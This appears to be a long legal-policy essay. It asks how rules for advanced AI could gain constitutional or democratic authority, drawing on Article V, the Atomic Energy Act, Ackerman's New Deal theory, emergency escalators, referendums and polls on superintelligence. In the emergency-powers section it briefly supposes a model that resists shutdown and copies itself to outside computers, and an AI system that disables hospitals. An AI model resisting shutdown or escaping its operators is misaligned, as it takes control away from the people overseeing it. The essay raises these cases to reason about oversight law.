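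The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, could take two centuries to ratify because Congress had set no deadline. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student at the University of Texas, noticed that the proposal was still pending and began a letter-writing campaign to state legislators. The delay did little harm because the rule is as easy to understand now as it was when Congress proposed it. An AI amendment could be out of date before it took effect.

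A deadline avoids that problem but can defeat a popular proposal. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have barred the denial of legal rights on account of sex, passed the House by 354 votes to 24 in 1971 and the Senate by 84 to 8 in 1972. Thirty states ratified it within about a year. Then the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly organised a campaign against it, and ratification stalled at 35 states. Congress extended the original seven-year deadline to 1982, but no more states ratified the amendment in that time.

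The amendment's status is still in dispute. Five legislatures voted to withdraw their approval, while Nevada, Illinois and Virginia ratified between 2017 and 2020, which brings the total to the required 38 if the withdrawals and the deadline don't count. President Biden declared in January 2025 that it was part of the Constitution, but the National Archives has not published it. So Article V doesn't always provide certainty, which is supposed to be its main advantage. The early lead also made supporters overconfident, because the procedure gave opponents the time they needed to organise.

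### Putting a technology under state monopoly by statute

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows how much an ordinary law can do. President Truman signed it on August 1, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress had spent much of that time arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should control the atomic programme, and the Act put it in civilian hands.

The Act transferred the army's bomb factories and laboratories to a new Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that could produce it. It banned patents on processes for making the material and on weapons that used it. The Act also created the "born secret" rule and cut off most exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists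 had worked on the bomb.

James Newman, a lawyer who helped draft the Act, and his colleague Byron Miller called it "an island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy. Supporters still had good reasons to think a statute was enough. Congress could rely on its war powers, the government already owned the plants, and the Act promised compensation to people who lost property or inventions. Only the secrecy rule raised serious free-speech doubts. The Supreme Court never ruled on the monopoly itself. In 1978 it upheld a related law that capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, treating the cap as ordinary economic regulation.

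By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, and American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 with a new one that let companies own reactors under a federal licence, allowed patents on civilian uses and made it easier to share information with allies. The government kept ownership of the reactor fuel until 1964, and it still has a monopoly on the weapons. Congress could make these changes by ordinary majorities because the original monopoly was set out in a statute rather than the Constitution.

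The government had paid for the atomic industry and built it in secret, so taking control of it cost private owners little, whereas an AI monopoly would require buying out the private investors who own the AI laboratories. Congress also protected the commissioners of 1946 from dismissal without cause, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it can no longer give a regulator that protection. The Act is good evidence that Congress can act quickly and drastically by statute, but weaker evidence that it could build the same institution for AI today.

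### Statutes that come to act like constitutional law

Parts of the 1946 settlement, including civilian control of the bomb and the born-secret rule, have lasted eighty years. The law professor William Eskridge and the political scientist John Ferejohn call laws that last this way super-statutes. They say a super-statute sets up a new framework of principles or institutions, sticks in public culture, and then influences law well beyond its own text. Standard examples are the Sherman Act of 1890, against business monopolies, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

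Eskridge and Ferejohn also think that super-statutes do and should affect how judges read the Constitution. *How Statutes Interpret the Constitution* (Yale Law Journal, 2011) accepts that some statutes become part of the country's basic structure but finds this further claim hard to justify. If judges adjust the Constitution to fit whatever the public has settled on, it is hard to see why the country needs judges who can strike down popular laws, or what protects a minority from the majority.

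The essay's solution is to treat some super-statutes as Congress's own interpretation of the Constitution, which judges could accept or reject. Congress could use this approach to protect human authority over government by declaring in a statute that "executive power" and "judicial power" mean power that people exercise, and that officials may not hand over final decisions to machines. A court could accept that as a fair reading of the Constitution. It couldn't accept a statute that protected an AI regulator from dismissal, because the Supreme Court has already interpreted the Constitution to forbid such protection.

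Ackerman's landmark statutes have to meet a higher standard than super-statutes, because he wants judges to give them full constitutional weight. He sees the two theories as complementary. He also points to France, where the constitutional court had found constitutional principles in ordinary statutes ten times by 2007.

An AI statute could be widely revered and still be repealed by a simple majority if enough powerful people wanted it gone. This happened to the Missouri Compromise of 1820, a statute that limited the spread of slavery in the western territories. In 1849 Senator Stephen Douglas said that it had been "canonized in the hearts of the American people", and Abraham Lincoln later took up the idea that it was sacred. Congress repealed the limit in 1854 in a bill that Douglas sponsored, and three years later the Supreme Court held that it had been unconstitutional all along.

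### Amendment by national vote

Akhil Amar, who like Ackerman teaches constitutional law at Yale, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that voters can amend the Constitution without Article V. He reads Article V's thresholds as a limit on officials who want to change the Constitution without asking the public. Amar argues that the founders believed a majority of the people could always alter their government, and that the text of Article V does not make it the only way to amend the Constitution. In his view, Congress would have to call a convention if a majority of voters petitioned for one, and a majority in a national vote could ratify what the convention proposed.

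This would suit AI in some respects. Voters would answer one question about one rule, which they can't do in an ordinary election, and neither the president nor thirteen small states could block the result. The country could hold the vote within months if the procedures for it existed.

The textual objection is that nobody would write such demanding thresholds if a bare majority could get around them. Article V also guarantees that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, which would mean little if a national majority could override it. History poses another problem for Amar, because Americans ratified the Constitution state by state. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1819 that "no political dreamer was ever wild enough" to think of merging the American people into one mass. Ackerman quotes this and replies that such dreams now seem plausible, though he would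 have Congress and the voters adopt a new referendum procedure first.

Levinson, in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution*, describes a tension that affects both theories, which is that the Constitution is written in the name of "We the People" but its framers deliberately left the people almost no direct part in governing. Amar can answer that ratifying a constitution is different from governing under one. But no court has adopted his theory, so an AI rule that voters adopted under it would face years of litigation over whether it was law. A bare majority could also use the method to take rights away, which should worry anyone who wants constitutional protection against a government with powerful AI.

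### How much AI could change in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate it would double nearly 7 times in the two years between federal elections and about 33 times in a decade.

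Nearly seven doublings multiply the horizon by about 100. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on checkable tasks, so by the next federal election they would handle tasks that take a person more than a working year. Thirty-three doublings would multiply the horizon by roughly ten billion, which is too large to give a meaningful task length. The calculation is meant to show how slow constitutional politics is, not to forecast AI progress.

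The answer also depends on how fast AI improves. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that models' time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which would give three or four doublings between elections and 17 in a decade. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's estimates of how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Models are improving fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

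Even three or four doublings between elections would cause trouble for a constitutional moment. Ackerman describes reform movements as racing against time, because idealism fades and opportunists join once a movement has power. AI would add a second time pressure, because a movement that won its first election on how to govern today's systems would ask judges ten years later to apply that mandate to systems its voters had not foreseen.

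Supporters can reduce the problem by writing rules about who decides, which go out of date more slowly than rules about what a machine can do. A requirement that an accountable person make the final decision to use force would mean much the same after ten years of progress. They can also start with a faster route and let the slower one follow. The states ratified the Twenty-Sixth Amendment in less time than METR's horizon now takes to double, and the Atomic Energy Act took a little over three doubling periods.

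### Emergency powers that expire

The president can act faster than Congress or the states. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he can declare an emergency and use powers that Congress has granted in many other statutes. On February 15, 2019, President Trump declared one over a "border security and humanitarian crisis" (Weitzman 2021). He used it to fund a border wall after Congress had refused to provide all the money he wanted. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

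Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, had already criticised the Act for this weakness. The Act originally let both houses together end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled out that method in 1983. The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but neither had done so by the time he wrote. A declaration lapses after a year, but the president can renew it.

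Ackerman wanted to replace this system after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He feared that every terrorist attack would produce a new layer of permanent repression, and he thought judges recovered from panics too slowly to prevent it. His solution gives the president broad powers at once and then makes them steadily harder to keep. In the present Congress, with every member voting, the thresholds would be:

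| Period | Approval needed | Representatives | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if Congress is away | None | 0 | 0 |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

At the last stage, 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman calls this design a supermajoritarian escalator. He expects it to restrain the president from the start, because a president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use his powers mildly. Opposition parties would also hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and see all the documents. The government could not censor political speech or change the basic laws on elections and the branches of government. South Africa's constitution offers a precedent for the escalator, since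 it requires 60 percent of the National Assembly to extend an emergency beyond the first few months.

The escalator would work best for a sudden AI disaster. Suppose an AI system disables hospitals across several states and people die. The president could order data centres to disconnect it and stop running similar models while investigators worked out what had happened. The emergency would be obvious, Congress would vote within days, and the opposition could check whether the president was using the crisis to shut down a company he disliked.

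A warning is much harder to handle. A laboratory might tell the president that a new model had resisted shutdown and copied itself to outside computers but had not yet hurt anyone. Ackerman would not allow a state of emergency on those facts, because he requires an actual attack. Security services always describe threats as serious, he argues, and the evidence is always secret, so a president could find a "clear and present danger" whenever he wanted one. That argument is at least as strong for AI, where the evidence might be a company's private records, which few outsiders could interpret.

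But Ackerman's rule also rests on his judgement that terrorism doesn't threaten the survival of the state. He says existential threats need a separate procedure and cites Canada's Emergencies Act, which has different rules for natural disasters, threats to public order, international crises and war. Superintelligence might belong in the existential category. A procedure for it could accept a warning as grounds for an emergency and compensate by granting much narrower powers, such as the power to pause training briefly but not to detain anyone or take over a company. Opposition leaders should see the evidence before the pause could be renewed.

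A lasting danger causes a different problem. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution for ending an emergency after one extension whatever the facts, because officials are tempted to break a law that doesn't fit reality. His own escalator could create the same temptation with AI. He assumes that the threat subsides along with the fear, but a dangerous model that anyone could run would be just as dangerous in the seventh month, when 21 senators could end the controls on it.

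The escalator also assumes that a president who loses the vote will give up the powers. This is reasonable while he depends on soldiers and officials who will obey the law, but less so if AI systems do their work. In that case, the safeguard would have to come earlier, in rules that stop a president from acquiring a force of them.

Other lawyers doubted the scheme even for terrorism. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that if frightened politicians can't be trusted with liberty, it's unclear why they would adopt Ackerman's escalator or respect it in a crisis. Ackerman's best answer is that Congress should pass it in a calm period, so that anyone who tried to repeal it during a panic would have to do so openly. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complained that the proposal was vague, including about the powers it would grant. Such vagueness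 would be a serious problem for AI, since "control of dangerous systems" could cover anything from shutting down one model to running the whole industry.

Ackerman concedes that his plan has no chance as an amendment, so he proposes a statute. That raises a legal difficulty, because a statute requiring 80 percent votes would bind later Congresses. He generally opposes such rules, and in the 1990s he campaigned against a plan to require 60 percent for tax increases. He makes an exception for emergencies because his plan would let the government hold people without the usual right to go to court, which the Constitution allows only in cases of "Rebellion or Invasion". Congress may therefore take extra care in using that power. An order to stop training an AI model would rest on the commerce power, which Congress uses routinely, so his exception doesn't obviously cover it.

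Congress could avoid this difficulty by dropping the rising thresholds and keeping the expiry date. Ackerman sees no constitutional problem with ordinary expiry clauses, and the Senate's 60-vote requirement for ending debate would already make most renewals hard. AI emergency powers that expired after six months would then mainly keep the situation stable while Congress wrote a permanent law. Congress took nearly a year to write the Atomic Energy Act, so it would need to draft most of an AI bill before the emergency began.

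## The New Deal as a model, and what voters decided in 1936

No official certifies a constitutional moment, so someone has to look back over a period's elections and laws and judge whether voters meant to change the Constitution. The New Deal is the best test of how well anyone can do this because, as the law professor Lawrence Lessig has noted, it left no constitutional text behind, unlike the founding and the years after the Civil War. Its value as a precedent for governing AI therefore depends heavily on what voters decided in the 1930s.

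### Ackerman's five phases

Ackerman has counted the steps differently over time. His 1991 book had four (signalling, proposal, public deliberation and codification), his 2007 lectures had five, and his 2014 book on the civil rights era had more. Daniel Taylor Young (2013), in *How Do You Measure a Constitutional Moment?*, works with the five-phase version, which fits the New Deal as follows:

| Phase | What happens | New Deal event | Date |
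|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | A leading institution puts fundamental change on the national agenda | Roosevelt wins the presidency | 1932 |
| Proposing | Reformers turn their programme into specific laws | Congress passes the main New Deal statutes | 1933–35 |
| Triggering | Voters get their first chance to judge the programme | Roosevelt wins re-election | 1936 |
| Ratifying | The resisting institution gives way, and reformers keep winning | The Supreme Court starts upholding New Deal laws, and Democrats win in 1938 and 1940 | 1937–40 |
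| Consolidating | Courts fit the change into the rest of constitutional law | The Court decides *United States v. Darby* and *Wickard v. Filburn* | 1941–42 |

Many movements want to change the Constitution, and most get nowhere. In Ackerman's account, constitutional change begins when a major institution takes up one movement's programme and everyone else has to respond. That institution is normally the presidency, although in the 1950s it was the Supreme Court, with *Brown*. On this view, Roosevelt's victory in 1932 started the argument but didn't commit voters to anything in particular.

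In the proposing phase, reformers have to put their demands into legal terms. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 recognised a right to bargain collectively, and union organisers marched with signs that read "The President wants YOU to join a Union!" After the Supreme Court struck down that Act in 1935, Congress restored the right in a separate labour law and created Social Security.

Ackerman compares the triggering election to the burden of proof in a trial. Before the election, neither side has clearly won the public over. A decisive victory means that the reformers have made their case, and defenders of the old order then have a short time to win back some central part of the national government. Ackerman's example is Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964 over Barry Goldwater, who opposed the Civil Rights Act. If Goldwater's supporters had won the next three elections and repealed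 the civil rights laws, Ackerman says, lawyers today would regard 1964 as "a mere blip".

For the New Deal, ratification began in 1937 with the Court's "switch in time", soon after Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint extra justices, and continued through two more elections. The Court then consolidated the change in *Darby* (1941), which let Congress set minimum wages and maximum hours, and *Wickard* (1942). The line between ratification and consolidation is loose, and Young's summary lists the election of 1868 under both.

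The political scientist Walter Dean Burnham, in *Constitutional Moments and Punctuated Equilibria*, accepts this sequence for the New Deal. But he finds six great upheavals in American history, of which Ackerman's three are the largest. He thinks Ackerman's dates fall towards the end of each of those three, and he doubts that the results are irreversible.

Young argues that the theory depends on voters' attention, because a triggering election matters only if voters knew they were deciding a constitutional question. If voters in 1936 were choosing based on the economy or the candidates' personalities, Roosevelt won a large majority but no more authority over the Constitution than any other popular president.

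### What Roosevelt asked voters to approve

Roosevelt won 61 percent of the popular vote against the Republican Alf Landon and carried every state except Maine and Vermont. Ackerman treats this landslide as the benchmark for later mandates. In *When the People Spoke, What Did They Say?* (1999), the historian William Leuchtenburg checked Ackerman's claim against the platforms, speeches, newspapers and polls of the time, and against letters in hundreds of manuscript collections.

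He found that Roosevelt had raised the constitutional issue early and then dropped it. A few days after the Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935, Roosevelt told reporters that the justices had left the country with a "horse-and-buggy definition of interstate commerce". He called this a great national issue but thought the country might take five or ten years to settle it. When a reporter asked whether he had a solution, he said, "No, we haven't got to that yet."

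The reaction was fierce, and within two weeks Midwestern Republicans were meeting under banners that read "Save the Constitution". Roosevelt made no further public criticism of the Court for a year, even after it struck down his farm programme in January 1936. Leuchtenburg gives three reasons for the silence. The economy was improving, and Roosevelt didn't want to give the Republicans a cause. He also expected the Court to make itself more unpopular if he waited, and he and his advisers had not yet agreed on a plan.

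The Democrats took a similar approach in their 1936 platform. They promised to maintain the Constitution's "letter and spirit", and to seek a "clarifying amendment" if the country's problems could not "be effectively solved by legislation within the Constitution". Attorney General Homer Cummings had asked for wording that suggested an amendment might not be needed, because he feared that a bolder proposal would let the Republicans turn the whole campaign into a debate about the Constitution.

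Roosevelt never mentioned the Court during the campaign that followed. He had reason to be careful, since a July Gallup poll put him ahead of Landon by only 51.8 percent to 48.2, and in October the *Literary Digest*, which had correctly called every presidential election since 1920, forecast a comfortable win for Landon. His silence let supporters deny that he planned to move against the judges. Just before the election, the popular historian Frederick Lewis Allen wrote in *Harper's* that enlarging the Court would be "too obviously a cowardly move" to be a serious possibility, but Roosevelt proposed it three months after he won.

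Henry Wallace, Roosevelt's agriculture secretary, claimed a generation later that he had urged the president to raise the issue in the last days of the campaign so that the president would have a mandate. This may be hindsight, but if Wallace remembered correctly, at least one cabinet member saw at the time the problem that Ackerman's critics would raise sixty years later.

### What Roosevelt's opponents told voters

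Voters heard a great deal about the Constitution anyway, mostly from Roosevelt's opponents. The Republicans pledged in their platform to "resist all attempts to impair the authority of the Supreme Court". Newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst ordered front-page editorials predicting that Roosevelt would change the Constitution and pack the Court. Former president Herbert Hoover demanded to know whether Roosevelt meant to "stuff the court itself". At Madison Square Garden, Landon asked whether Roosevelt would put an amendment to the people or get around the Constitution by tampering with the Court. He answered each question with "no one can be sure", and the crowd began to chant it with him.

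The Court's critics were just as loud. On the night the Court invalidated the farm programme, police in Iowa cut down effigies of the six justices who had voted against it. In 1936 alone, members of Congress introduced more than a hundred bills to curb the Court, including one to enlarge it to fifteen justices. The dissenting justices criticised the majority so harshly that one of Roosevelt's aides suggested quoting them instead of having the president attack the Court himself, and Roosevelt approved the idea.

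After the election, interior secretary Harold Ickes argued that all this amounted to a mandate. The Republicans had told voters that a vote for Roosevelt was a vote to undermine the courts, and the voters had returned "an overwhelming verdict". The Democrats, he said, had merely rested their case without addressing the jury. This argument probably persuades people who already wanted the Court changed. But voters may not believe an accusation if the candidate gives them no reason to, and then their votes don't approve what he was accused of planning.

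The evidence on what people believed is mixed. At a Washington journalists' dinner in the spring of 1936, a character in a comic sketch explained that a president who found the public was strong for the Supreme Court would "shut up mighty quick—till after the election". Some Americans evidently saw through the silence, though others, such as Allen, did not. Landon said in early 1937 that he had wanted to force Roosevelt either to reveal his intentions or to stay quiet and lose any claim to a mandate, but at about the same time he told someone else almost the opposite.

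The two parties also disagreed less about the text of the Constitution than about the size of government. Just before the Republican convention, the Court struck down New York's minimum wage for women, and even conservative newspapers were appalled. The Republicans responded by supporting state minimum wage laws, which they said were possible "within the Constitution as it now stands". The Democrats left themselves room to argue that federal laws were possible without an amendment too. A voter who read both platforms could reasonably have concluded that the Constitution did not need to change.

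Voters did have a clear choice about government. Roosevelt told the Democratic convention that a modern government had obligations to protect the family and the home and to help people struck by disaster, and boasted that his administration had built "new instruments of public power". Landon warned of a regimented society and claimed that workers on Social Security would have to wear identification tags around their necks. Roosevelt won overwhelmingly in steel towns and working-class districts. Black voters, most of whom had supported Hoover in 1932, moved to the Democrats and stayed with them.

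### What the polls recorded

Scientific polling was new in 1936, and only a few poll questions bear on the Constitution. Leuchtenburg collected the results from Gallup and another early pollster, Elmo Roper.

| Question | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the Court recently protected people from rash laws, or stood in the way of their will? | April 1936 | Protected 39%, stood in the way 22%, most others no opinion |
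| Should there be an amendment allowing minimum wage laws? | 1936 | Democrats 84% yes, Republicans 51% yes |
| Should the Court be more liberal in reviewing New Deal measures? | About the time of the election | Democrats 80% yes, Republicans 22% yes |
| Should there be limits on the Court's power to strike down acts of Congress? | About the time of the election | Yes 41%, no 59% |
| Do you favour compulsory old-age insurance? | November 1936 | Yes 68%, no 32% |
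| What is the most vital issue before the American people? | Around the turn of the year | Neither the Court nor the Constitution in the top nine answers |

These answers are more consistent than they first appear. Most people wanted the New Deal's benefits, and most Democrats wanted the Court to stop blocking them. But a majority wanted the Court to keep its powers, and few people considered any of this the country's main problem. The minimum wage question is the best evidence for Ackerman, since it asked directly about an amendment and even Republicans split almost evenly. It is also evidence that supporters could have openly asked for an amendment.

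Gallup's early samples leaned Republican. His final forecast in 1936 underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by about seven percentage points. If the question about limiting the Court underestimated support by the same amount, actual support was about 48 percent, still less than a majority and far below Roosevelt's own vote.

Barry Cushman, a historian of the New Deal Court, concluded in 1998 that the justices could hardly have read the 1936 election as a constitutional referendum. Leuchtenburg did not find a single letter in the collections he searched that even implied that the writer was amending the Constitution by voting. He writes that Ackerman "goes much too far" in saying that Americans were consciously doing so. But he thinks critics should concede that Americans did support "a change in their governing philosophy", as Ackerman argues. He admits that nobody can be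 sure how voters reconciled their support for big government with their reverence for a Court that had been striking it down.

Voters can approve of what a government is doing without considering whether it needs new constitutional authority to do it, which matters to anyone who wants to use 1936 as a precedent. A president who won a landslide on a promise to control AI companies would have good evidence that voters supported the policy. To claim that they had also approved new constitutional authority, the president would need to have told them that the Constitution stood in the way.

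### The objection that nobody asked the public

In 1992 the legal historian Michael Klarman criticized the claim of a mandate. He argued that Roosevelt had scarcely mentioned the Court in the campaign, and that any mandate might have covered only the rulings that a bare majority of justices had made against the New Deal, because even many liberals thought some of the laws the Court struck down unanimously were badly drafted. Leuchtenburg agrees with the first point but corrects the second. The Court struck down only one significant New Deal law unanimously, the National Industrial Recovery Act, so Klarman's exception was small.

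In *What's a Constitution for Anyway?* (1996), Larry Kramer raises a more basic problem. He grants for the sake of argument that constitutional moments happen, but asks what people consent to during one. He says the public in the late 1930s was arguing about specific laws, mainly those regulating national markets and establishing Social Security, and that nobody asked it to adopt the broad principles judges later drew from those laws.

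Ackerman gives judges a large part in this. He compares the country to a train with the judges in the last carriage, looking back. They can see how the major moments of constitutional history fit together, and they work out general principles that the people at the time did not state. In his 1991 book he used New Deal principles to help justify *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 decision that let married couples use contraceptives. He argued that Americans had once protected private life through property and contract, and that after the New Deal weakened those protections, courts had to protect it in other ways.

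Nobody voted on that argument in 1936. Kramer thinks voters would probably have refused to authorise such a wide reordering if asked, and says Ackerman acknowledges this. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that voters accepted federal regulation of the economy, because the laws they were arguing about depended on it. An AI mandate would have similar limits. If voters knowingly backed a law licensing powerful models, they would have accepted that Congress may license them, but judges could not fairly cite that vote as a mandate to expand presidential power over other industries.

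Terrance Sandalow, in *Abstract Democracy*, accepts much of Ackerman's history. But he doubts that the people made the decisions Ackerman attributes to them, or that anyone could show it if they had. He thinks gradual change, through many exchanges between institutions and citizens, would explain the facts at least as well. This puts him close to the adaptation account of the New Deal.

### Ackerman's reply

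Elections are about many issues at once, so the result can't show what voters thought about any one of them. Ackerman calls this the "bundling problem". His first reply is that voters seldom choose members of Congress or state legislators for their views on a proposed Article V amendment, yet lawyers treat a ratified amendment as the voice of the people without asking what voters were thinking. If bundling discredits the New Deal, he says, it discredits amendments too.

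He also argues that the objection applies to a different kind of constitution, one that puts constitutional questions to a referendum, as some countries and many American states do. The United States lets elected representatives decide when they have a mandate, but reformers can sustain that claim only if they keep winning until they control all three branches. He thinks both methods have flaws, because referendum voters may know little about the issue and representatives may write laws that differ from what the public understood.

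Ackerman also does not treat a landslide as ratifying everything the winner wants. He sorts the issues of 1964 by how ready each was for decision. The country had argued about civil rights for ten years, and the two candidates plainly disagreed about it, so Johnson's victory counted as a trigger. The War on Poverty was only months old, so the election only put it on the agenda. Johnson had promised continuity in foreign policy, and his victory changed nothing there.

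For 1936, federal regulation and social insurance pass the same test, because the parties had fought over them since 1933 and the candidates offered opposite views. Court reform fails, because Roosevelt had not proposed it. This conclusion is close to Leuchtenburg's and more defensible than the claim that voters knowingly amended the Constitution.

Young, who studied under Ackerman and admires the theory, still finds the reply "plainly insufficient". If winning enough elections were all that mattered, the theory would only describe how successful movements succeed. But Ackerman also bases the elections' authority on how seriously citizens take the question and how deep their support is, and a list of victories can't prove these claims about what people think.

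The comparison with Article V is also weak in one respect, because an amendment at least has an agreed text, while lawyers have to infer the constitutional principle behind Ackerman's statutes afterwards.

Ackerman is also inconsistent about polls. He calls them crude measures at best, yet he cites 1964 surveys, in which 60 to 70 percent of Americans supported the civil rights bill, as a sign that Johnson was not using Goldwater's unpopularity on other issues to impose an unwanted law. That is a sensible use of polls, and applying the same approach to 1936 supports a mandate for old-age insurance but counts against one for limiting the Court.

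His stronger evidence may come from after 1936. From 1940 until they chose Goldwater in 1964, the Republicans nominated presidential candidates who accepted the basic premises of the New Deal. A party that wants to win gives up a position only when it thinks voters have rejected that position for good. But the Republicans gained about 80 House seats in 1938, one of the two elections that are supposed to have ratified the change, and the war in Europe overshadowed the other. The record fits gradual acceptance over a decade better than a decision at any one election.

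### Counting words in the newspapers of the 1860s

Young wanted harder evidence that voters pay special attention to the Constitution during Ackerman's constitutional moments. He tested the theory on Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, where Ackerman's claims are specific. In 1866 the Republicans campaigned for Congress on the proposed Fourteenth Amendment, while President Andrew Johnson campaigned against it. Two years later the Democrats threatened to undo its ratification if they won. If the theory is right, public discussion of the Constitution should have peaked around those two elections and then faded.

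No polls exist from the 1860s, so Young used newspapers instead. He and Brandon Stewart, a Harvard doctoral student in government who specialised in statistics, analysed more than 19,000 pages published between 1866 and 1884. Software turned scanned pages into text, removed common words and counted the rest. A topic model then searched for groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, without being given subjects to look for. In the 1866 articles, one group included "constitution", "congress", "amendment", "union" and "rebellion", and Young took it as a sign of constitutional debate. It accounted for 8.37 percent of the text.

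Young and Stewart compared 15,322 front pages from the second halves of 1866, 1868, 1870, 1872 and 1884. Constitutional discussion was highest in 1866 and 1868 and declined gradually afterwards, as Ackerman's theory predicts. Young points out that it would have been strong evidence against the theory if the newspapers had hardly discussed the Constitution, or had discussed it equally in every year.

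He also calls his conclusion "rather modest", since nobody should be surprised that newspapers covered major amendments after a devastating civil war. Almost any theory of Reconstruction would predict the same peak. The front pages also skip 1876, when a disputed presidential election led to the end of Reconstruction. The legal scholar Michael McConnell has argued that this was a constitutional moment in its own right. If discussion rose again that year, it did not decline smoothly from 1868.

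In a 2014 review of the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Pat Gudridge questioned what the word groups mean. The second largest group in 1866, at 8.25 percent, included "nashville", "cotton", "diseases" and "stock". It was nearly as prominent as the constitutional one, but nobody would call it a turning point in American history. Gudridge also found little trace of Ackerman's sequence of stages in the word lists. He suggested studying Southern newspapers separately, because many white Southerners opposed the amendment and some fought the new racial order with terror.

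Even a perfect measure of attention would not show whether voters consented. A topic model ignores word order, so an editorial demanding the amendment and one denouncing it can look almost the same. Newspapers also reflect what editors chose to print. Young's case was easier because voters could read the proposed amendment before the 1866 election. Voters in 1936 had no such text, so his result can't show that they thought they were changing the Constitution.

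The 1936 campaign shows that the press can be a misleading guide to what voters care about. More than 60 percent of newspapers opposed Roosevelt's re-election, and many warned about the Court and the Constitution until the last week. A topic model would probably find plenty of constitutional discussion in their coverage. But Roosevelt won in a landslide, and when Gallup asked voters what mattered most, they named other issues.

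## Obtaining a democratic mandate for AI rules

Roosevelt's supporters could only argue after the fact about what the 1936 vote had meant, but people who want fundamental rules for AI can plan ahead to collect better evidence. They would need more than one method to show that most people support the particular rule, that they care about it enough for it to influence their votes (which political scientists call salience), and that their support survives hearing the case against it. The last matters because a considered judgement carries more authority than a first reaction.

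| Instrument | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated elections fought on the issue | Support lasted while opponents had several chances to reverse the change | Whether voters chose the winners because of this issue |
| Referendum | Most of those voting accepted one proposal | Whether they understood it, and what a vague question authorised |
| Citizens' assembly or deliberative poll | What a cross-section of the public thinks after studying the matter | Whether everybody else would agree |
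| Survey | How many people favour a stated option on a given day | Whether they care, and whether other wording would change the answer |

### What votes and assemblies can prove

An election is evidence of a mandate for a rule only if the candidates disagree about it, as Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater did over civil rights in 1964. Democratic and Republican voters mostly agree on AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That agreement helps a bill through Congress, but it makes an electoral mandate harder to prove, because voters can't show their support by choosing one party over the other. An AI rule would meet Ackerman's conditions more easily if a major party campaigned against it and lost.

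A referendum avoids this problem by putting one proposal to everybody. The United States has never held a national one, but Switzerland has used them to govern a dangerous technology. On the same day in September 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year ban on new nuclear power stations, with 54.5 percent in favour, and rejected a complete phase-out, which got 47 percent. In 2003, after the ban had expired, they voted against renewing it. Voters could evidently distinguish a pause from a phase-out and change their minds when the pause ended. But those proposals were short and specific. In 2016 the British voted to leave the European Union without choosing among several very different ways of leaving, and politicians spent more than three years arguing about which one voters had authorised.

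Citizens' assemblies choose ordinary people by lottery, give them weeks or months to study a question, and ask for a recommendation. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion, and in April 2017, 64 percent of its members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then examined the question, and in May 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly alone would not have been a mandate, since 99 people can't consent for a country, but it meant that a representative group had debated the question before the referendum settled it. This sequence is the best model for an AI amendment or a new referendum procedure.

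### What Americans have told pollsters about superintelligence

Surveys are the only one of these instruments that researchers have used widely on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults, who first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that the same public affairs firm polled 1,000 registered voters a year later. The AI Policy Institute, which studies AI risks and policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for the pace of development.

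| Survey | What respondents considered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | How companies should develop superhuman AI | Never 30%; only once it is confirmed safe and controllable 34%; by normal business processes or as fast as possible 16%; ambiguous 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control" (paraphrased) | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
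| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | Oppose 58% |
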